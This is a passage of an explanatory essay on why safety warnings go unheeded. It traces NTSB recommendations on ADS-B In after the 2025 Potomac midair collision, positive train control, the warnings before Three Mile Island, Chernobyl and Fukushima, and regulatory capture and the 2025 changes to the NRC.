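| ADS-B In (a traffic display for pilots) | 2006 or 2008 | None by December 2026 | Perhaps 2031 |

### An investigator that cannot give orders

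Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes aviation rules, certifies aircraft and directs air traffic, so if it investigated crashes, it would often be investigating itself. Homendy (2026), the board's chairwoman, says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the law requires the board to find the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country, along with major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water.

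The board doesn't decide who should pay damages or go to prison, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses may talk more freely as a result, and investigators can look beyond the last person who made a mistake.

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. The transport secretary has 90 days to answer one and can reject it. The board can then mark the response as unacceptable, repeat the request and complain to Congress. In February 2026 Homendy told senators, in remarks the NTSB published, that the board had made 25 new recommendations to the FAA after a 2009 crash near Buffalo killed 50 people. The board eventually closed ten of them as "unacceptable action".

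There is a decent argument for keeping the NTSB's recommendations non-binding. Its investigators ask what would have prevented a particular accident, without having to weigh the cost. A regulator must consider that cost because money and engineers spent on one hazard aren't available for another. If the NTSB could impose rules, it would also end up investigating accidents that its own rules had helped to cause.

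### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA.

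Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report such events confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

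People have filed more than two million reports. Because they choose what to report, the total can't show how often something happens. A single report can reveal a hazard that nobody had noticed, but someone still has to act on it.

### Ground-proximity warning and TCAS

The Virginia crash also led the FAA to require ground-proximity warning systems on large airliners. The FAA issued the rule within weeks of the crash and gave airlines about a year to install the systems. Each system uses a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height and calculates how fast the ground is getting closer. An aircraft 1,000 feet above the ground and descending at 3,000 feet per minute would hit the ground in 20 seconds, so the system plays a recorded warning to pull up. The NTSB had urged the FAA to consider such devices since the early 1970s, and several airlines were already buying them before the rule.

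The first ground proximity warning systems measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its warning began, and 159 people died. A newer version compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. In 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring the newer version by 2005.

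A ground-proximity warning protects the aircraft that carries it, whatever equipment other aircraft have. Preventing collisions is harder because it depends on equipment in both aircraft. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and engineers soon worked out the basic principle of a warning device. What matters is the time left before the aircraft meet, which is roughly

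τ = r / c

where r is the distance between them and c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots have 30 seconds.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses this calculation. It sends radio signals to the transponders (devices that answer radar) on nearby aircraft and calculates distance from how long each reply takes. If τ falls too low, TCAS alerts the pilots to look for traffic. If τ falls further, it instructs them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that they don't send both aircraft in the same direction.

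After a 1969 collision in Indiana killed 83 people, the NTSB first recommended collision avoidance equipment for all civil aircraft. Collisions between airliners and light aircraft then killed 144 people over San Diego in September 1978 and 82 over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, in August 1986. In December 1987 Congress ordered airlines to install a collision avoidance system called TCAS on larger airliners, and they had finished by the end of 1993.

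Part of this two-decade delay had technical causes, though Homendy presents it as official delay. The designs of the 1960s needed very accurate clocks and worked only between aircraft carrying the same expensive equipment. In the mid-1970s, engineers turned to the transponders that many aircraft already carried, and the FAA settled on TCAS in 1981. By the definition used for boilers, the fix probably didn't exist in 1956 or 1969. It is fairer to blame officials for the years after 1981, which include the Cerritos collision.

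Flying has become much safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of death worldwide was about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell 39-fold, or by more than 7 percent a year. Much else improved too, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from accident investigation, but they make it hard to argue that a system of non-binding advice can't work.

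### What ADS-B In shows a pilot

An aircraft with Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Out broadcasts its satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second. An aircraft with ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows the traffic on a cockpit screen or tablet. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that the display can include another aircraft's direction, relative altitude and flight number, and that some systems also give spoken warnings. Ground stations can also relay the positions of aircraft that have only an ordinary transponder, if radar detects them.

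ADS-B In can warn pilots closer to the ground than TCAS can, but unlike TCAS, it doesn't by itself tell them how to manoeuvre. TCAS gives no climb or descend instructions below about 1,000 feet and no spoken alerts below about 500. Its designers set these limits because aircraft near an airport are often close together for good reasons, and pilots come to ignore a device that keeps raising false alarms.

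Since January 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their positions using ADS-B Out, but it has never required ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts. As a result, many pilots can't see the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

### The collision of 29 January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was approaching Reagan National Airport, beside the Potomac River in Washington. The controller asked its crew to switch to a different runway, and they agreed. An Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight was following a route down the river that passed beneath the approach to that runway.

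One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airplanes. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to the other runway, but the cockpit recording shows that the word "circling" didn't reach them. The jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he could see it and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for less than a second, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people aboard died.

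TCAS warned the jet's crew of traffic 19.5 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for the system to tell them how to avoid it. Investigators simulated the alerts that ADS-B In would have added (NTSB, 2026). The jet's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision, and a second alert 35 seconds before it. The helicopter crew would have had an alert 48 seconds before the collision, if the equipment played it through their headsets.

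The FAA has long assumed in its guidance that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. The jet's crew had more time than that, but they also had to find the helicopter at night against city lights. A warning 40 seconds sooner that included the helicopter's direction would have given them a much better chance. The simulation can't show what any of the pilots would have done, and the helicopter crew already believed they were watching the right aircraft. Homendy called the accident "100% preventable". That seems right, though ADS-B In wasn't the only way to prevent it, and perhaps not the easiest.

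The investigation listed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route as a probable cause and the missing technology as a contributing factor. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes how an airplane had earlier come within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. Local controllers formed a working group, which recommended moving or removing the route. The FAA did neither, and closed the dangerous stretch only after the collision.

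The NTSB's preliminary report of March 2025 counted 85 near misses between helicopters and airliners around the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about two a month. In each, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the FAA for failing to analyse near-miss data properly or act in time. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data near major airports, so its safety staff didn't know that crews routinely flew above the route's altitude limit.

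### How often the NTSB asked

Homendy said at the board's January 2026 meeting that the board had recommended 17 times since 2006 that ADS-B In be required, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. The board's published account of its earlier recommendations doesn't list 17. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* dates the recommendation to 2008 instead, and Homendy has also spoken of more than 20 years. The count of 17 probably includes repeated requests.

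The best documented early request is from 2008, when the FAA was preparing its rule on ADS-B Out. The board said that ADS-B In would make an "immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially around airports. The FAA adopted the ADS-B Out rule in 2010 without requiring ADS-B In because it considered the standards for ADS-B In too immature, which was reasonable at the time.

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to start writing a rule that would require ADS-B In at the busiest airports by 2020. The FAA had issued no such rule by 2018, when Congress directed that any resulting rule should have no effect. Congress therefore shares the blame that the NTSB places on the FAA.

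In 2019 two sightseeing aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people. In 2021 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In for air tours in crowded areas and for all charter and commuter flights. The FAA replied in June 2023 that its existing rules were adequate, and repeated this in November 2024, less than three months before the Washington collision.

The FAA could have adopted all of the 2021 recommendations and still left both aircraft without the equipment, because the recommendations covered neither scheduled airliners nor Army helicopters. People often overlook this when they suggest that a different answer would have prevented the collision. The broader 2008 request would have helped if it had led to a rule that covered the jet. At the investigative hearing after the collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In wherever it requires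 ADS-B Out.

### Two bills and no law

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, which would require aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031. The Pentagon endorsed the bill, then withdrew its support days before the House voted, citing unresolved costs and operational security risks. NATA's *Congressional Update* (2026), from a trade association for aviation businesses, explains that House leaders brought up the bill on 24 February under a fast procedure that allows no amendments and needs a two-thirds majority. The bill fell one vote short of that majority.

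House committee leaders had a competing bill, the ALERT Act, which covered helicopter routes and controller training as well as equipment. Two days after the failed vote, the NTSB said it couldn't support that bill because, among other omissions, it did not require ADS-B In. The committees amended the bill and passed it unanimously in March. The board said the amended text met its 50 recommendations, according to Newsmax's *House Panels Advance Sweeping Aviation Safety Bill* (2026). The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10.

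The two chambers still had to agree on a single bill. *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026) points out that none of the 50 recommendations was law by late July. On 17 November negotiators announced an agreement in principle that civilian aircraft would need ADS-B In wherever they already need ADS-B Out. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports that negotiators had still not settled the rules for military aircraft in early December. The Army had planned to resume training flights near the airport that month but put them off after legislators and the NTSB objected.

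Nearly two years after the collision, then, almost everyone in Congress supports some version of the fix, and nobody has to install it.

### What the objectors say

Military objections concern both cost and secrecy. The secrecy objection applies only to ADS-B Out, because an aircraft that only receives broadcasts does not reveal its position. This objection is serious for some missions but much weaker for a training flight past a civilian airport. The Black Hawk was on such a flight when it flew without broadcasting, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

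Private owners worry about cost and about others using their broadcasts, for example to charge airport fees. The ALERT Act tries to address both concerns by allowing portable receivers and restricting use of the data. Airline pilots want something stronger, and their union argues in AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* that airliners need a full ADS-B In system that supports traffic alerts and collision avoidance. The ALERT Act also relies on ACAS X, a successor to TCAS that uses ADS-B data and can give instructions at much lower altitudes. In CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, victims' families say that such equipment isn't ready to buy and that airlines would respond by asking for exemptions.

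The cost looks modest for light aircraft. Eno puts a receiver and display at 1,500 to 3,000 dollars, and Homendy says a few hundred dollars is enough for an owner who already has a tablet and headset. She counts 281 deaths since 2008 in midair collisions and losses of separation, or about 16 a year. If 100,000 light aircraft still need a 2,000-dollar unit, equipping them would cost 200 million dollars. If the units then prevented half of those deaths for ten years, the cost would be about 2.5 million dollars per death prevented, well below the roughly 13 million that the transport department uses as the value of preventing one. Both assumptions are guesses, and the estimate leaves out airliners and military aircraft, which are more expensive to equip.

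A study of flights from 2013 to 2017, which Eno cites, is the most impressive but least trustworthy evidence for ADS-B In. It found that aircraft with the equipment had 53 percent fewer accidents and 89 percent fewer fatal ones, relative to how much they flew. Midair collisions are a small share of accidents in private flying, so traffic alerts can't explain reductions that large. ADS-B In also shows weather, which probably helps, but owners who chose to buy it may have been more careful or had newer aircraft.

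### Positive train control

The railway example lasted longer, and the objectors had a better case. Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed, and brakes it automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a section where people are working. The NTSB first recommended this kind of control in 1970, after two commuter trains collided in Connecticut. The railways resisted for decades because of the cost, and their regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, didn't require it.

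On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, who had been sending text messages, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Just over a month later, Congress made positive train control compulsory on the main passenger lines and many freight lines, with a deadline of 2015. The railways weren't ready, and Congress gave them until 2018, with extensions to 2020. In December 2017 a passenger train took a curve far too fast at DuPont, Washington, where the railway had not yet switched on the system, and three people died. The railways finished installing it across the required network at the end of 2020, fifty years after the first recommendation.

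The NTSB counted 305 deaths since 1969, or about six a year, in accidents that positive train control could have prevented. The regulator expected the system to cost roughly $13 billion over 20 years. That is more than $100 million for each death prevented, not counting injuries and damage, and the regulator's analysis found that the costs were about 20 times the safety benefits. On those figures, positive train control was hardly a fix at a bearable cost, and a regulator that declined to require it was not negligent.

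Congress required positive train control, but ADS-B In still isn't compulsory, although it looks like far better value, at least for light aircraft. The NTSB had recommended both for years, so its endorsement can't explain the difference. Disasters help to get recommendations adopted, as the crashes at Chatsworth, Cerritos and the Virginia mountain did, but the Washington collision killed more than twice as many people as Chatsworth and has not yet produced a law.

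## Ignored warnings at nuclear reactors

Unlike the NTSB's recommendations, the warnings before the three best-known nuclear accidents were mostly internal memos, letters and unpublished calculations, and few of the people running the reactors saw them.

A reactor's operators must always be able to stop the chain reaction, remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing afterward, and keep radioactive material inside the plant if the fuel is damaged. In the chain reaction, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Radioactive fragments left in the fuel produce heat even after the reaction stops. An hour after shutdown, this heat is still about 1 percent of full power, which in a large reactor is some 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the chain reaction stopped on time but the cooling failed, while at Chernobyl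 the reaction itself ran out of control.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open on the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the controls had sent a signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

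Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so the water level there rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators had learned in training to watch that level. They were afraid the pressurizer would fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the fuel was then above the water, and it overheated and partly melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, found that the fuel would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone.

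In September 1977, operators had made the same mistake at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose, and they interfered with the emergency pumps. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

At least three people saw what this meant. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this error. In February Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered and damaged the fuel, and urged the company to send its customers clear instructions. In April Babcock & Wilcox received a similar analysis from Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee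 Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, and took nine months to reply. The Kemeny Commission found that neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC passed any of these warnings on to the plants. Babcock & Wilcox also hadn't told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times on its reactors before the accident.

The fix was a page or two of instructions, at the cost of some staff time and postage. The commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the reactor could be repaired, but the reactor never ran again. The commission said the warning "fell between the cracks". Babcock & Wilcox's customer service department asked whether running the pumps for longer might cause a different problem, and got no answer for months. Nobody at the company seems to have decided to keep quiet to save money.

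The NRC had the same weakness. Its staff often raised and studied important safety questions, but nobody was responsible for making sure they were settled. If staff labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected many plants, no single plant had to solve it before getting a licence. The NRC also concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, although a government study had found in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely and could do as much damage. The Kemeny Commission said that, on the study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this one within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

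The warnings probably don't stand out only because investigators went looking for them afterwards. Most concerns that engineers raise come to nothing, but this one followed a real event on a similar reactor, three people reached it separately within four months, and acting on it would have cost almost nothing. Several people had foreseen the operators' mistake, though Perrow may well be right that nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of failures.

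The containment building, a thick concrete shell around the reactor, worked as intended. About 7.5 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine stayed in the cooling circuit, and no more than 17 curies escaped. The commission quoted one estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. It concluded that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

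### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a design that used water to cool the fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons so they would split uranium more readily. The water also absorbed some neutrons. If it boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the reaction could speed up and boil more water. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so losing it slows the reaction.

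Operators controlled the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the operators pulled the rod up. When the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

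In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the crew at Chernobyl was running an electrical test at low power with almost all the control rods raised. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power rose so steeply that the reactor blew apart. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concludes that the rods' design was probably a decisive cause, though other features of the reactor could have led to the same disaster. Two workers died that night, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, which is usually treatable.

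Physicists had measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to change the rods and to stop operators from raising them all the way, but neither happened. According to a letter reporting the measurements, translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, staff had already seen a slightly smaller effect at Chernobyl.

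The effect reported in that letter was small, which helps explain why nobody hurried. Most neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, but a small fraction, written β, appear seconds later, and these delayed neutrons keep the reaction slow enough to control. If something speeds up the reaction by more than β, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and the power can multiply many times in a second. At Ignalina, lowering the 24 emergency rods together sped up the reaction by only 0.03β, or 3 percent of that threshold.

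The effect was much worse with most of the other rods out of the core. Soviet investigators later calculated that the shutdown system worked well with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, but with only 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. Chernobyl had about 8 on the night of the accident. The Ignalina measurement showed that the rods could speed the reaction up instead of slowing it, but someone still had to ask how large the effect might be in the worst case. The IAEA advisers found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

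After the accident, Soviet officials told the advisers that they had made these changes to the remaining RBMK reactors, or were completing them.

| Feature | Before the accident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control rods | Water below the graphite | No water column at the bottom, longer absorbing section |
| Time to lower the rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Fast emergency system | None | 24 extra rods, effective in under 2.5 seconds |
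| Control available in the core | Equivalent of at least 15 rods | Equivalent of 43 to 48 rods |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Lowest power for steady running | No limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

Little of this needed a new invention. In the first draft of the RBMK, in 1965, the absorbing section of the rods covered the whole height of the core, and later versions shortened it. The more enriched fuel cost more to use because it went with extra absorbers that waste neutrons, and the original designers had wanted as much energy as possible from each load. But an instruction to keep more rods in the core would have had little downside beyond some lost flexibility, and it would probably have prevented this accident.

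Several things stood in the way of acting on the warnings. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Secrecy kept information from operators, and the Chernobyl staff did not know what had caused a similar accident near Leningrad in 1975. Soviet engineers also lacked some knowledge, because they had no computer models that could simulate the whole core until shortly before the Chernobyl accident. Even so, the design broke written Soviet safety rules in several places, and the designers had not listed the violations, although the rules required them to.

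In August 1986 Soviet officials blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and the IAEA's advisers largely agreed. In 1992 the advisers withdrew much of that judgment because several of the supposed violations hadn't been against the rules. They still thought the crew had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor wasn't in the planned condition. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for it, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that if a reactor can explode in conditions its operators can't avoid, the only answer is to forbid its operation. He wasn't neutral, but the advisers also held that a plant should withstand its operators' mistakes as far as possible.

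The reactor also lacked a full containment building. Its enclosure could withstand two of its roughly 1,700 fuel channels bursting at once. When many more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne lid and tore the remaining channels apart. A building like the one at Three Mile Island might have contained the accident, as people often say, but nobody has shown that it would have. The American reactor melted slowly, whereas this one exploded. Such a building would also have been very expensive to put around so tall a reactor. The rods are a much clearer example of a known fix.

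### Fukushima and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The three reactors then running at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high swept over the site, which stood 10 metres above sea level. It flooded the backup generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Without power for cooling, all three reactors melted down.

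TEPCO had designed the Fukushima plant's defences for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, which it raised to 6.1 metres in 2009. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake scientists said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the deep trench off that coast, including the part opposite Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had such a tsunami modelled, and the water reached 15.7 metres. That figure is how high the water would climb on land at the south end of the site. At the plant's seawater intakes, the same model gave 8.4 to 10.2 metres, so the usual comparison of 15.7 with 5.7 somewhat exaggerates the gap. If the model was right, the plant was badly under-protected by either measure.

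The engineers told Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, that a sea wall might cost tens of billions of yen (several hundred million dollars) and take about four years. In July 2008 he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Another plant, Onagawa, was closer to the centre of the earthquake and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 metres above the sea. All three reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter there. When the company was choosing the site in the late 1960s, the expected tsunami was only about 3 metres, but Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, insisted on higher ground. At Fukushima, TEPCO had instead cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres,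 which put the reactors on firmer rock and made it cheaper to pump up seawater.

Onagawa shows that a Japanese company could build for a much larger tsunami with the knowledge of the time. But the plant's escape was narrower than admirers usually say. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left less than a metre to spare. Water still got into one reactor's basement and disabled some of its backup equipment, and only one of five outside power lines kept working. The coast around Onagawa had suffered severe tsunamis in 1896 and 1933, so Hirai's caution was easier to defend there than it would have been at Fukushima.

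### Was Fukushima preventable?

In *Why Fukushima was preventable* (2012), the nuclear policy analysts Acton and Hibbs argued that the accident could have been prevented and that TEPCO and the regulator had fallen short of international standards. Both paid too little attention to evidence that very large tsunamis hit that coast about once in a thousand years, and TEPCO failed to follow up the 2008 calculation. Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu, who study tsunamis, reached the same conclusion in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015). They found mistakes in TEPCO's earlier hazard studies that almost no experienced tsunami engineer would have made, and could see no good reason why neighbouring plants had prepared for such different waves.

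The argument that critics are relying on hindsight is stronger than it first looks. The 2008 figure came from a trial calculation that assumed an earthquake off Fukushima. No historical record placed such an earthquake there, and another government body had declined to plan for one. Asking experts to check the method was not absurd. A wall would have taken four years to build, so one begun in July 2008 would have been unfinished in March 2011. The real earthquake was also far larger than the one in the model, and its tsunami came ashore along a wider front. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held by three votes to one that the state was not liable, because a wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out. Japanese courts have also acquitted TEPCO's former executives of criminal negligence.

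This is a good defence of not having a wall. It is a weaker defence of the meltdowns, because TEPCO had cheaper and quicker ways to protect the cooling:

- It could have sealed the rooms that held the generators and switchgear, or moved some of that equipment uphill. A flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999 had led French operators to improve their protection.
- It could have kept portable pumps and generators on high ground. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site, and Japanese regulators knew of the order.
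- It could have copied the owner of the Tokai plant, further down the coast, which had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after a new local estimate. The work was not quite finished, but two of the three pumps for its backup generators kept running.

Fukushima Daiichi provides some evidence that such measures would have worked. It had six reactors, and one air-cooled generator at the sixth stood high enough to survive. Workers used it to cool the fifth and sixth reactors. Those two had been shut down for maintenance and needed less cooling, so the comparison isn't perfect.

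A rough calculation suggests that TEPCO should have acted even if it doubted its own model. If a tsunami large enough to flood the plant comes once in a thousand years, and the plant had 20 years left to run, the chance of a flood in that time was about 2 percent. Acton and Hibbs remark that the clean-up might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the damage came to $200 billion, the expected loss was about $4 billion. A manager who gave the model only a one in ten chance of being right would still have faced an expected loss of $400 million. The wall would have cost about that much, so the case for building it was close, but watertight doors and a few generators on a hill would have cost a small fraction of that.

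### Capture and independence

The Japanese parliament's own inquiry into the Fukushima accident published its findings in July 2012. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry's ten members, who included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident, held 900 hours of hearings. They described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, as regulatory capture. Their summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, blames the "manmade" accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

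A regulator can come to serve its industry in this way without anybody taking a bribe. The industry usually has most of the expertise, so officials depend on it for information, and some expect to work for it later. Each concession also makes the next one harder to refuse, because a regulator that demands an improvement is admitting that it approved unsafe plants. The Japanese inquiry found that regulators had told the power companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of electricity, and had then asked the companies to write the justification for that decision.

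A regulator is independent if it can rule against the industry, and against any part of the government that promotes the industry, without risking its budget or its officials' careers. It also needs enough expertise of its own to know when to rule against them. Japan's safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to PreventionWeb's *'Fukushima tragedy could have been avoided'*, the Carnegie Endowment, which published Acton and Hibbs's paper, blamed a lack of independence from both the industry and the agencies promoting it.

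Moving a regulator into a separate body isn't enough to prevent capture. Congress split the NRC from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, more than four years before Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission still found traces of the old promotional attitude, such as a reluctance to apply new standards to plants that already had a licence. But capture doesn't explain everything that went wrong there. The NRC failed to act on the warning about stuck valves because it had no system for doing so, not because it was suppressing the warning to please anyone.

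In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the industry ministry. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was the first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules, and the old agency had seemed unable to make such decisions.

### When caution costs lives

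A regulator can also fail by being too strict. If its rules make nuclear power so expensive that people burn coal instead, the smoke kills people, and nobody holds an inquiry into their deaths. The website Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill roughly 200 people a year. The coal figure comes from older European plants, and modern ones with good filters kill fewer people, but the gap is so large that this hardly changes the comparison.

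Some of the best evidence comes from countries that closed reactors after Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that Germany's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In Japan, where nearly all reactors stopped, Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that higher electricity prices made people heat their homes less, which they estimated caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. Radiation from the accident has killed at most a handful of people so far, while officials in Fukushima attribute more than 2,300 deaths, many among elderly patients, to the evacuation and its aftermath. The German and Japanese studies measure the effects of shutdowns, which were partly political decisions, so they are better evidence of the harm from losing nuclear power than of the harm from any particular safety rule.

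It's harder to show that regulation made new reactors so expensive. American construction costs rose several-fold from the late 1960s, and plants still being built at the time of the Three Mile Island accident were among the most expensive. Builders had to change designs during construction as the NRC issued new requirements. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus showed in 2016 that costs fell slowly in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors. This suggests that reactors don't have to be expensive.

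But the American slump began before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, largely because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast and interest rates were high. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed much of the rise in cost to engineering, supervision and falling productivity on building sites, and only part of it to safety requirements. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, together cost about $35 billion and came seven years late, partly because construction started before the design was complete. Excessive regulation probably kept some coal plants running, but it was not the only cause of American nuclear power's decline.

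The two kinds of failure are connected, because an accident that good rules would have prevented tends to lead to many new rules, some of them useless. In 1979, the Kemeny Commission thought that the NRC's regulations were already so long and complicated that people confused obeying them with being safe, and that adding more could make plants more dangerous.

### The overhaul of the American regulator

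On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to make a final decision on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, to reorganise and cut staff, and to revise its regulations wholesale. He also ordered it to reconsider two principles behind its limits on radiation. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small the dose. The other is that plants should keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when the doses are already below the legal limit.

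Supporters argue that the NRC has protected Americans from remote risks while ignoring the harm done by the power plants that run instead. They point out that only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Faster licensing has support in both parties. In 2024 large majorities of each voted for the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. Reviews have since sped up. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished the safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming, designed by TerraPower, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27.

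Critics worry most about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, without giving a public reason, and a Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned soon afterwards. The White House now reviews the agency's major rules before they are issued. Critics also object that experienced staff have left just as companies are applying to build unfamiliar reactors, and that a fixed deadline puts pressure on reviewers to approve designs they don't yet understand.

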